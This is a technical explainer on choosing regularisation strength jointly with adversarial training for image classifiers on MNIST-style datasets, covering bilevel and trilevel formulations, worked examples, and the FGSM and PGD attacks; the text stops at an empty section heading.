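# Tuning regularisation and adversarial training together in image classifiers

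## Image classifiers, worst-case perturbations and nested optimisation

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as the digit a person wrote or the kind of garment in a photograph. Developers build one by fitting many adjustable numbers, called weights, to labelled examples. The classifier may match these examples too closely and do worse on new pictures. The usual remedy is regularisation, whose strength the developer must choose. The classifier may also fail on a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly. The usual remedy for this is adversarial training, which fits the weights to altered pictures. A regularisation strength that suits ordinary training may not suit adversarial training, so there is a case for treating regularisation and adversarial training as a single optimisation problem.

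### Weights, loss and gradient

A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). We write x for this list, y for the correct label and w for the classifier's weights. The classifier computes one score per class from x and w, and a standard last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss ℓ(w; x, y) measures how bad the output is. The common choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

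Training lowers the average loss over many examples. The gradient of that average, ∇L(w), lists the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, w ← w − α∇L(w), where α is the step size.

The loss depends on the pixels x as well as the weights w, so anyone who knows w can hold it fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x. A small step up that gradient changes the picture so that the classifier does worse.

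### The images, and what each part of the data is for

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 × 28 grey pixels. Its creators took the digits from two groups of writers, Census Bureau employees and high school students, and mixed the groups so that the training and test images would resemble each other. It is now an easy dataset. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) note that many networks easily get below 0.5% error and that people can read essentially every digit.

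Fashion-MNIST has exactly the same format as MNIST, including the split into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, but replaces the digits with clothing. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, shrank product photographs from the retailer Zalando to 28 × 28 grey pixels and sorted them into ten classes: T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. The task is a good deal harder than MNIST. One of their support vector machines (a classical type of classifier) scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST with the same settings. Part of the difficulty is that some classes, such as shirts and coats, look much alike at this size. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) cites a human accuracy of only 83.5% on the dataset.

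Experiments on joint tuning also use datasets related to MNIST. USPS holds 9,298 digits from postal envelopes, at 16 × 16 pixels, and some are illegible even to people. QMNIST is a reconstruction of MNIST from its source files and includes 50,000 test digits that the creators of MNIST never distributed. KMNIST, which Clanuwat and colleagues introduced, has the size and format of MNIST but shows ten characters of cursive Japanese script from 18th-century books.

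Experimenters fit the weights on training data, then choose settings such as the regularisation strength using validation data, which play no part in the fitting. They measure accuracy on test data after making those choices. Neither MNIST nor Fashion-MNIST comes with a validation set, so experimenters who need one have to take it from each dataset's 60,000 training images.

Researchers have used the MNIST test set for decades, and many have surely let it guide their choices. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, used the recovered digits to measure the harm. A small convolutional network made 0.82% errors on the official test images and 1.08% on the 50,000 that nobody had seen before, so the official error rate was slightly too low. But the ranking of classifiers was largely the same on both sets, and for support vector machines the settings that did best on the official images also did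 best on the recovered ones. Yadav and Bottou also point out that an error rate near 1% on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of about ±0.2 percentage points. A gap of 0.1 points between two separately published results therefore means very little, although comparing two classifiers image by image on the same test set can detect much smaller differences.

### Regularisation, and why training loss cannot choose its strength

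A common form of regularisation adds the squared size of the weights to the quantity that training minimises:

L_train(w) + λ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ ≥ 0 is the regularisation strength. The penalty pulls weights towards zero, so a weight stays large only if it improves the fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty, while a very large λ pushes every weight so close to zero that the classifier gives nearly the same output for every picture.

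λ is a hyperparameter, a setting that stays fixed while the weights are fitted. It is tempting to pick it the same way as the weights, by lowering training loss, but this always gives the same useless answer. With λ = 0 the fitted weights minimise L_train itself. No other weights can have a lower training loss, and that includes the weights from any positive λ. Adding the penalty to the score does not help, because the penalty is never negative and so can only make the total larger.

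A model with a single weight shows why choosing a positive regularisation strength λ requires data that was not used to fit the weights. Suppose the training loss is (w − 2)² and the validation loss is (w − 1.6)², and they differ only because of which examples happened to fall into each set. Minimising (w − 2)² + λw² gives w = 2/(1 + λ). The training loss at this w is zero when λ = 0 and rises as λ increases, so minimising it over λ would always give λ = 0. The validation loss is zero when 2/(1 + λ) = 1.6, which gives λ = 0.25.

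The effect shows up on real images too. Xiao and colleagues ran a linear support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST with a constant C that multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so that a larger C means weaker regularisation. Raising C from 1 to 100 lowered test accuracy from 83.9% to 82.7%. (Anyone who picked C from those figures would be tuning on the test set.)

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

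An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed in order to make a classifier fail. The change is the perturbation, δ, and the classifier receives x + δ in place of x. The idea is of interest only if δ is small, since turning a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8 and getting the answer "8" is no failure at all. The attacker therefore works within a perturbation budget ε, and the usual way to measure δ against it is the maximum norm, or ℓ∞ norm:

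‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all pixels i, which must not exceed ε

With ε = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, every pixel may move independently by up to a tenth of the range. Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, so on an MNIST digit the black background can only rise, at most to a very dark grey, and the white strokes can only fall, at most to 0.9. This leaves a faint haze over a digit that is still legible. Yadav and Bottou compared their reconstructed training digits with the originals in the same norm, after correcting for whole-pixel shifts, and found a largest difference of 3 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.012, which is about an eighth of the 0.1 budget.

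Such a small change can do damage because it acts on every pixel at once. A linear classifier for two classes computes a score by multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the shift is about 1.6 (ignoring the limits on pixel values at 0 and 1). If the score is the log-odds, this changes the odds by a factor of nearly five.

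The same sum connects attacks to regularisation, because smaller weights mean a smaller shift, so a penalty on weights gives some protection. But the penalty also weakens the response to the strokes that identify a 3, and it does not depend on which pixels an attacker would use. Adversarial training addresses attacks directly by recomputing harmful perturbations as training proceeds and fitting the weights to the perturbed images.

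Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a particular attack and budget, so it has no definite meaning unless both are stated.

### Problems with other problems inside them

Choosing λ and training against an attacker have the same mathematical shape. In both, one party makes a choice, another responds with the solution of its own optimisation problem, and the quality of the choice depends on the response. This is a bilevel problem. In the notation used here, the general form that Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues give in *Bilevel Learning*, a survey of the field, is:

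minimise F(u, v) over u, subject to v ∈ argmin over v′ of f(u, v′)

"Argmin" means the set of values at which a function is smallest. The upper variable is u and the lower variable is v. Each candidate u defines its own lower problem. Solving that problem gives a response v*(u), and the upper objective F is then evaluated at the pair (u, v*(u)).

For hyperparameter selection, u is λ and v is the weights. The lower objective f is the training loss plus the penalty, and F is the validation loss. The one-weight example above was a bilevel problem small enough to solve by hand. The response was 2/(1 + λ), and substituting it into the validation loss left an ordinary problem in λ alone.

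For adversarial training the weights move up a level. Now u is w and v is the collection of perturbations, one for each training image:

minimise over w the average over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The attacker maximises the same objective F that the learner minimises, so the lower-level objective is f = −F. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) describes min-max problems as this special case of bilevel problems, and as much simpler to handle.

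The chain rule explains the difference. Changing u affects F directly, and also indirectly by changing the response v*(u). In a min-max problem without constraints on v, the response maximises F, so F is flat in v at that point. The indirect part is therefore zero, and the learner can treat the attack as fixed while taking a step. In hyperparameter selection, the indirect part generally remains, because the weights minimise the penalised training loss and the validation loss is generally not flat at those weights. λ does not appear in the validation loss, so it affects that loss only through the fitted weights, and this effect takes a lot of computation to work out.

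The definition is unambiguous if each u has exactly one best response, but in neural networks many sets of weights can fit the training data equally well and still differ on the validation data. The optimistic version of the problem assumes the response that suits the upper level best, and the pessimistic version assumes the one that suits it least. Grazzi and colleagues observe that a unique solution is rare in machine learning, although the most widely used methods assume it. In practice, where training starts and when it stops determine which weights the tuner receives.

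### Two lines of work and where they met

The bilevel idea comes from economics. Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 thesis described a leader who moves first and a follower who observes the move and responds, and researchers in mathematical optimisation took up the model in the 1970s. According to Grazzi and colleagues, machine learning researchers first developed gradient methods for hyperparameters without referring to this literature. Kristin Bennett and her co-authors then made the connection explicit in a series of papers between 2006 and 2010, mostly about support vector machines.

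Work on adversarial examples developed separately. *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (Zheng and Li, 2025) traces it back to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that imperceptible changes could make neural networks misclassify. Goodfellow and colleagues then found a fast way to compute such changes, and Madry and colleagues later cast adversarial training as the min-max problem above.

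Researchers first combined the two lines of work to study poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the learner ends up with bad weights. In adversarial training, the attacker instead alters the inputs of a given classifier. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studied regularisation and poisoning together as a bilevel problem with several objectives. Its successor, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), reported that regularisation gives substantial protection when its strength is relearned for the specific attack, using a small set of trusted data.

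Sato, Tanaka and Takeda (2021), in *A Gradient Method for Multilevel Optimization*, treated the tuner, the attacker and the learner as separate levels of one optimisation problem. As far as they knew, their experiments were the first to test a three-level model on real problems. Their attacker poisoned training data, and the problems were small regressions, such as predicting wine quality, each with 40 training rows. *Provably Convergent Federated Trilevel Learning* (2023) spread the computation over several machines, but its robust tuning experiments also used only regression.

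The joint problem was first tested on image classification in December 2024. In *Unlocking TriLevel Learning with Level-Wise Zeroth Order Constraints*, Jiao, Yang and Jian (2024) chose the strength of a squared-weight penalty by validation loss while training against perturbed images, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, USPS and QMNIST. Their method uses function values instead of gradients. The joint problem therefore has a far shorter experimental record on images than either adversarial training or hyperparameter tuning. *A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* (2025) returned to tabular data, such as wine quality and California house prices. It explains that removing the top level of the joint problem leaves something close to min-max adversarial training, while removing the bottom level leaves ordinary hyperparameter tuning.

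## Writing the problem down: who chooses what, and in which order

In the joint problem, an attacker chooses the perturbations δ, a learner chooses the weights w, and a tuner chooses the regularisation strength λ. In most experiments one program fills all three roles, but it is useful to separate them because the solution depends on what each party knows when it chooses.

### Three problems in one notation

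Let L_train(w) be the average loss on the unaltered training images and L_val(w) the average loss on the unaltered validation images. The experimenter sets the budget ε beforehand. If the experimenter also fixes λ, adversarial training is the problem

minimise over w: R_ε(w) + λ‖w‖²

where R_ε(w), the robust training loss, is the average over the training images i of

max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

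The attacker cannot change the penalty, so it is outside the maximum. The formulas here leave out the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

Tuning λ without an attacker is the problem

minimise over λ ≥ 0: L_val(w*(λ)), subject to w*(λ) ∈ argmin over w of L_train(w) + λ‖w‖²

Sato and colleagues illustrate the problem with ridge regression, a linear model with squared error and a squared-weight penalty. In this case, the learner's response w*(λ) has an exact formula. There is no such formula for a neural network, so the tuner has to train the network to find the response to a given λ.

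The joint problem puts the attack inside the learner's problem:

- Tuner: minimise over λ ≥ 0 the validation loss L_val(w*(λ))
- Learner: subject to w*(λ) ∈ argmin over w of [average over i of ℓ(w; xᵢ + δᵢ*(w), yᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²
- Attacker: subject to δᵢ*(w) ∈ argmax over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(w; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), for every i

The tuner picks the λ whose fitted weights do best on the validation images. The learner takes λ as given and picks the weights that minimise the penalty plus the loss on attacked training images, knowing that the attack will change when the weights do. The attacker takes the weights as given and picks, for each training image separately, the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. λ affects the attack only through the weights.

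The learner and the attacker have opposite goals for the same quantity, the loss on the altered training images, so their two levels can be combined into the single function R_ε(w) + λ‖w‖². The three-level problem then becomes a bilevel problem whose lower level contains a maximum.

The levels differ greatly in size. On MNIST, the tuner chooses one number, while the attacker chooses 784 for each image used in training. That comes to about 39 million numbers if the experimenter holds back 10,000 of the 60,000 training images for validation.

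Three-level problems are also hard in a formal sense. A feasible point is a triple (λ, w, δ) in which δ is a best attack on w and w is a best response to λ. Jiao and colleagues note that finding even one such point is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every problem of this kind. *First-order Constrained Trilevel Optimization Over Distributed Networks for Robust Coreset Selection* (2026), whose top level chooses weights for the training examples instead of λ, adds that going from two levels to three moves the problem up to the next class in the standard hierarchy of computational difficulty, even when every function is linear. Practical methods therefore solve the lower levels only approximately. Jiao and colleagues defend this by treating each lower level as a soft constraint, which a solution may violate somewhat and still be useful.

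### Order of play

A model with a single weight shows why the order of choices matters. The model has one training example with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is ½(w(1 + δ) − 1)², the budget is |δ| ≤ 0.1, and λ = 0.

If the learner chooses w after seeing δ, it can set w = 1/(1 + δ) and get a loss of exactly 0. If the learner must choose w first, the attacker pushes the prediction further in whichever direction it already errs, so the worst-case loss is ½(|w − 1| + 0.1|w|)². This is smallest at w = 1, where it equals ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. It rises to about 0.0105 at w = 0.95 and about 0.0120 at w = 1.05.

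For any loss function, a learner who moves second does at least as well as one who moves first. The two orders give the same value when the loss is convex in w and concave in δ, and the sets of allowed choices are convex and bounded. Here the loss is convex in δ, so the attacker prefers the ends of the interval to its middle, and at w = 1 both ends are equally good. A neural network's loss is generally neither convex in w nor concave in δ, so the order may change the value.

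The same example shows what goes wrong if the learner treats the latest attack as final. If the current attack is δ = 0.1, the learner fits it perfectly with w ≈ 0.909. The attacker then switches to δ = −0.1, which raises the loss to about 0.0165. The learner responds with w ≈ 1.111, the attacker switches back to δ = 0.1, giving a loss of about 0.0247, and the learner returns to w ≈ 0.909. This cycle repeats forever without reaching w = 1. Each move is the best response to the previous one, but the learner is solving the problem in which the attacker moves first.

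The two orders correspond to different threats. In a test-time attack, the attacker responds to weights that are already trained, and the developer perturbs the training images only to prepare the model for such attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training images first, and the learner then responds to them.

A poisoner usually wants the fitted classifier to fail on clean data. In the one-weight model, an attacker who wants to raise the loss on the altered example gains nothing by moving first, because the learner always brings that loss to zero. If the attacker instead wants to raise the clean loss, meaning the loss on the unaltered example, they would choose δ = −0.1. The learner then fits w ≈ 1.111, and the clean loss is about 0.0062. A description of an attack therefore has to include the attacker's objective as well as when the attacker moves.

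### Three published versions

All three published formulations put λ at the top and judge it by clean validation loss. They differ in the two levels below.

| Version | Second level | Innermost level | Limit on the perturbation | Penalty on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | attacker | learner | a cost proportional to its squared size | smoothed ℓ1 |
| Jiao and colleagues | learner | attacker | none in the printed formula | squared size |
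| *A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* | learner | attacker | a cost proportional to its squared size | smoothed ℓ1 |

The ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The smoothed version rounds off the corner at zero so it has a gradient everywhere. Both versions that use it write the regularisation strength as e^λ, which keeps it positive without a separate constraint.

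Sato and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons training data to make the model less accurate, but the objective they give the attacker is the refitted model's error on the poisoned training data, minus a penalty for the perturbation. As in the one-weight example, this differs from aiming to cause errors on clean data.

*A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* swaps the lower two levels, on the grounds that the new order reflects min-max adversarial training more accurately. This is right for a test-time attack, but the earlier order still suits a developer who fears that someone has already corrupted the training set.

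Replacing a hard limit on the perturbation with a penalty has side effects that depend on the order of the choices. In both papers' experiments, the model is linear and the loss is squared error. For a training row with error r, the innermost attacker in *A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* chooses the perturbation δ to maximise (r − w·δ)² − (c/d)‖δ‖², where d is the number of weights and c = 0.1. Both terms grow with the square of the perturbation, so the best attack is finite only if ‖w‖² is below c/d, which is about 0.009 for the eleven features of the wine data. For larger weights the objective has no maximum, and the perturbation stays finite only because the algorithm stops after finitely many steps. The order used by Sato and colleagues avoids this problem because their learner refits after every change and can always predict zero. This limits what the attacker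 can gain, while the penalty keeps growing with the perturbation.

If only the attacker's objective includes a cost, it is no longer the exact opposite of the learner's objective, so the two levels no longer reduce neatly to one function.

In distributed trilevel zeroth-order learning (DTZO), the method of Jiao and colleagues, the innermost problem maximises the loss over the noise, with no limit on the noise's size and no penalty for it. Taken literally, this would let an attacker make a linear classifier's loss arbitrarily large for any nonzero w, so the learner's only defence would be w = 0, which gives every picture the same answer. Anyone who uses the formula has to add a limit, and the solution depends on which limit they add.

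At the top level of DTZO, the tuner minimises the loss on clean validation images, so it does not select λ for robustness directly. Robustness comes from the learner's training on attacked images, and the tuner then picks whichever of the resulting classifiers does best on clean ones. Jiao and colleagues score their experiments by the average of clean accuracy and robustness to adversarial images, but their tuner does not optimise that average.

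In the one-weight model, letting the attacker perturb the validation examples can change the choice of λ. With the attacker innermost and a penalty λw², the learner stays at w = 1 for every λ up to 0.045, because the worst-case loss has a corner there. For larger λ, the learner chooses w = 0.9/(0.81 + 2λ). Suppose the validation set has two examples with x = 1, one labelled 0.6 and the other 1.2. The clean validation loss is lowest at w = 0.9, so the tuner picks λ = 0.095. If the attacker may also perturb the validation examples by up to 0.1, the best weight is about 0.861 and the tuner picks λ ≈ 0.117. This improves the robust validation loss by only about 1%, though the gain could be larger or smaller on real data.

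The tuner can instead control the budget. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, study classifiers that do badly on particular groups, such as a classifier of celebrity photographs that associates blond hair with women and then fails on blond men. Their learner trains against perturbations of the network's internal representation of each picture, with a separate radius ε_g for each group g. The tuner leaves λ fixed and chooses these radii to minimise the validation loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss.

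Tuning the radius ε makes sense when it stands for an unknown amount of natural variation within a group. It makes less sense when ε describes a particular attacker, because the tuner can make the problem easier by shrinking ε and so assuming a weaker attacker. Shen and colleagues also leave only the network's final linear layer to the learner and move the rest of the network to the top level. This makes the learner's problem convex, as most bilevel algorithms require. But the validation images now help to fit most of the network, so they are no longer an independent check on it.

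### How the budget changes the effect of λ

Without an attacker, the learner in the one-weight model responds to λ with w = 1/(1 + 2λ). Using the clean validation set above, the tuner would then choose λ ≈ 0.056, compared with 0.095 when the learner trains against attacks. A value tuned for ordinary training is therefore wrong for adversarial training, even with the same training data, validation data and penalty.

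The shift can also go the other way. Suppose the training set has two examples with x = 1, labelled 0.6 and 1.2, and the validation set has one example with x = 1, labelled 0.85. With λ = 0, the attack now lowers the weight from 0.9 to about 0.861, so less regularisation is needed. The best λ falls from about 0.029 without the attacker to about 0.007 with one.

A linear classifier for two classes shows more of the mechanism. The label y is +1 or −1, and the score is w·x + b, where b is a constant. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and a larger margin means more confidence. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

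The attacker wants the smallest margin within the budget. As in the earlier calculation for a linear score, this means moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, here δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ) for pixel j. Each pixel then contributes −ε|wⱼ| to the margin, which gives

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

Take w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 0.5) and the label +1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and ‖w‖₁ is 3. With ε = 0.1, the attacker moves x to (0.9, 0.6) and the margin falls to 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. This is a drop of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which matches the formula. The logistic loss rises from about 0.201 to about 0.263.

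This derivation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper's printed formula multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which is correct only for y = +1. For y = −1, it would make the attack reduce the loss. The correct loss under attack is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))) for both labels.

The ℓ1 norm appears because the budget limits each pixel separately. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of δ instead, the margin would fall by ε times the Euclidean length of w, which is closer to the squared-weight penalty. A squared-weight penalty mainly discourages a few large weights, while an attack with a per-pixel budget also discourages many small ones.

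λ matters here because the attack does not always stop the weights from growing. Doubling w in the example doubles the margin under attack, from 1.2 to 2.4, and cuts the loss from 0.263 to about 0.087. If some w classifies every training image correctly under attack, the learner can keep lowering R_ε by scaling w up, and with λ = 0 the problem has no finite solution. The attack then influences the direction of w, since it favours weights with a large margin relative to ‖w‖₁, and the penalty settles its length.

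When the attack budget ε reaches 0.5, the attack removes the example's whole margin, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and scaling w no longer helps. Above 0.5, larger weights in the same direction increase the loss, so adversarial training already pushes the weights towards zero. A λ that usefully limited the weights at a small ε may then shrink them too much.

### Why an attack is not an added ℓ1 penalty

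The term ε‖w‖₁ differs from ordinary ℓ1 regularisation with strength ε because it is inside the logarithm, where it reduces the margin, whereas a penalty would be added to the loss outside the logarithm. If ε‖w‖₁ rises by a small amount and the clean margin stays the same, the loss rises by only a fraction of that amount, 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin under attack. The fraction is about 0.23 at m = 1.2 and below 0.01 at m = 5, so the term has almost no effect on images that the classifier gets right with confidence. For an image that it gets badly wrong, the fraction is close to 1, and the attack acts almost like an added penalty.

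Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the pressure from adversarial training can therefore fade as training succeeds, whereas a real ℓ1 penalty never does. They also warn that this may not happen, because a model that already underfits will underfit more under adversarial training.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) takes a more favourable view of ordinary penalties. A model with random initial weights fits badly, so with a medium budget such as 0.25, the attack behaves like an added ℓ1 term for much of training. On this account, it is not a defect that a penalty stays switched on, provided the experimenter tunes λ carefully. The two positions are compatible. They differ on how much of training takes place before the fraction becomes small, which depends on the data, the model and ε.

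With ten classes, an ℓ1 penalty approximates adversarial training less closely. To make a linear classifier prefer class k to the correct class y, the attacker would align δ with the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Each rival class requires a different δ, but the attacker can apply only one. An ℓ1 penalty on all the weights treats every output as if the attacker could perturb it independently, so it overestimates the damage. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the overestimate is worse in a network with several layers.

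Their MNIST experiments fit this explanation. They used maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, and got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than ε, and left the network with over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no regularisation benefit.

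Despite that result, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) suggests that λ can affect robustness in a network as well as in a linear model. The paper compares two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST with weight decay (in effect a squared-weight penalty) of 0.0001 and 0.1. Fooling the network with the stronger penalty took larger perturbations, and these made more sense to a human eye. The demonstration covers ten images and two settings, and the paper says that high weight decay is clearly no panacea.

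### From weights to gradients in deep networks

In a deep network no single weight vector multiplies the pixels, so ‖w‖₁ loses its role. The closest replacement is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, ∇ₓℓ. If ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear over the whole budget, the same pixel-by-pixel argument gives

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(w; x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(w; x, y) + ε‖∇ₓℓ(w; x, y)‖₁

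Adversarial training then resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the input gradient. For the linear classifier above, the approximation gives 0.256 at ε = 0.1, where the true value is 0.263. At ε = 0.25 it gives 0.338, which is noticeably below the true value of 0.387, even though the logistic loss is the only source of curvature. In a deep network the gradient can also change direction within the budget, so a penalty computed at x may fail to account for a damaging perturbation some distance away.

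Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, reach a gradient penalty by a different route. They start from random perturbations with mean zero and expand the logarithm of the predicted probability around x. Averaging over the perturbations cancels the first-order term, because pushes in opposite directions balance out. Of the second-order terms, one involves the curvature of the predicted probabilities, and the authors drop it by arguing that it averages to zero for an ideal classifier. What remains is

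½ × average of gᵀΣg

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class with respect to the picture, and Σ records how strongly the perturbations of each pair of pixels vary together. They estimate Σ from real adversarial perturbations, so the penalty falls most heavily on the patterns that attackers use.

The derivation assumes that the perturbations are small and that the classifier is already close to the best possible one. The first assumption is doubtful on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, and the second is false early in training. The result also describes an average over noise, while R_ε is a worst case. The gap can be large because random noise on MNIST's 784 pixels seldom points in a harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested maxout networks on MNIST under a single-step attack. Networks trained with random noise of ±ε on each pixel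 still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training.

Even where the approximation is good, a gradient penalty does not replace the weight penalty, whose strength is λ. Roth and colleagues call the two complementary. Their gradient penalty depends on the data and acts mainly around the training images, whereas they expect a weight penalty to have most of its effect in parts of the input space where no training image constrains the classifier.

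## Finding the worst-case perturbation during training

Adversarial training alternates between finding a harmful perturbation of each image in a small batch and taking one gradient step on the weights using the perturbed images. Finding the exact worst-case perturbation is infeasible for a neural network, so training has to use an approximate attack. The choice of attack largely determines how much computation training takes, and a poor choice can leave the network with no robustness.

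### One step or many

The cheapest common attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes the rule that is exact for a linear classifier and applies it to a network:

1. Compute g = ∇ₓℓ(w; x, y), the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Set δ = ε sign(g), so that every pixel moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.
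3. Clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Draw a random δ with every entry between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient g at x + δ.
3. Add α sign(g) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project: cut every entry of δ back to between −ε and ε, then clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
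5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. The budget limits each pixel separately, so the projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. With ε = 0.3, a pixel of value 0.05 may end anywhere from 0 to 0.35. If a step takes it to −0.02, the projection returns it to 0.

The one-weight model from the previous section, with loss ½(w(1 + δ) − 1)² and |δ| ≤ 0.1, shows why PGD's random start helps. At w = 1 and δ = 0, the gradient with respect to δ is zero, so FGSM leaves the example unchanged and the loss stays at 0. PGD starts at a random nonzero δ, follows the gradient to one end of the interval and reaches the worst-case loss of 0.005.

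The usual MNIST setting is ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 steps, from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). A black pixel can only get brighter, so 30 steps can move it across its whole allowed range, and the other ten allow it to change direction.

Each attack step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more pair of passes. Ordinary training therefore takes one pair per image, FGSM takes two, PGD-7 takes eight, and 40-step PGD takes 41. With 50,000 MNIST training images, 40-step PGD increases an epoch, in which the network trains on every image once, from 50,000 pairs to about two million. Training from scratch with 40-step PGD at ten values of λ takes roughly as much computation as 410 ordinary training runs.

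On MNIST, the extra computation for PGD training greatly improved robustness. Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. After PGD training, it scored 98.8% on unaltered images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and the strongest of 20 random starts.

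Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD gets close to the real maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images per dataset. The perturbations it reached were far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. This is why one random start per image is usually enough in training, particularly as the learner draws a new one in every epoch. The evidence only covers attacks that follow gradients, and they acknowledge that isolated, much worse perturbations could still exist.

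Training against a strong attack can also fail when the network is small. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Because a large λ restricts what a network can fit, raising λ under a strong attack may cause the same failure.

### Why the learner may hold the perturbation fixed

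The best attack depends on the weights, so it might seem that the learner has to differentiate through all 40 attack steps. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, says that this is unnecessary when the attack is exact. For one image, let

R(w) = max over allowed δ of ℓ(w; x + δ, y)

and let Δ*(w) be the set of perturbations that reach this maximum. Suppose that the allowed set is closed and bounded, and that ℓ and its gradient with respect to w are continuous. Then R has a slope in every direction d, equal to

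max over δ* in Δ*(w) of d · ∇_wℓ(w; x + δ*, y)

If there is only one best attack δ*, this reduces to ∇R(w) = ∇_wℓ(w; x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed. Training can therefore find the perturbation first, then update the weights as if the perturbed image were ordinary data, without differentiating through the search.

The first section's argument for a response without constraints also applies to a pixel strictly inside its limits. A pixel at a limit generally has a nonzero gradient that pushes it against that limit, so it stays there when the weights change slightly and also contributes nothing to the slope.

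In the one-weight model at w = 0.95, δ = −0.1 is the only attack that maximises the loss. Holding it fixed gives a gradient of 0.9 × (0.855 − 1) = −0.1305. For weights between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss is ½(1 − 0.9w)², and differentiating it directly gives the same gradient at w = 0.95.

*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that when several attacks tie for best, the theorem guarantees only a set of subgradients, which is enough for many convex problems, but not every subgradient in the set is necessarily a good direction. Suppose two perturbations are equally harmful and their loss gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −1). A step against the first gradient lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 1, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the first weight would have reduced both losses.

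Mądry and colleagues say that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at an inner maximiser gives a descent direction, but this example contradicts that. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the objection and a 2023 remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several maximisers together to look for a good direction. Exact ties between maximisers are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties are likely to be common, given how similar the losses from 100,000 starts were. A large weight update could then lower the loss on one perturbation and raise it on another.

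### When the attack is only approximate

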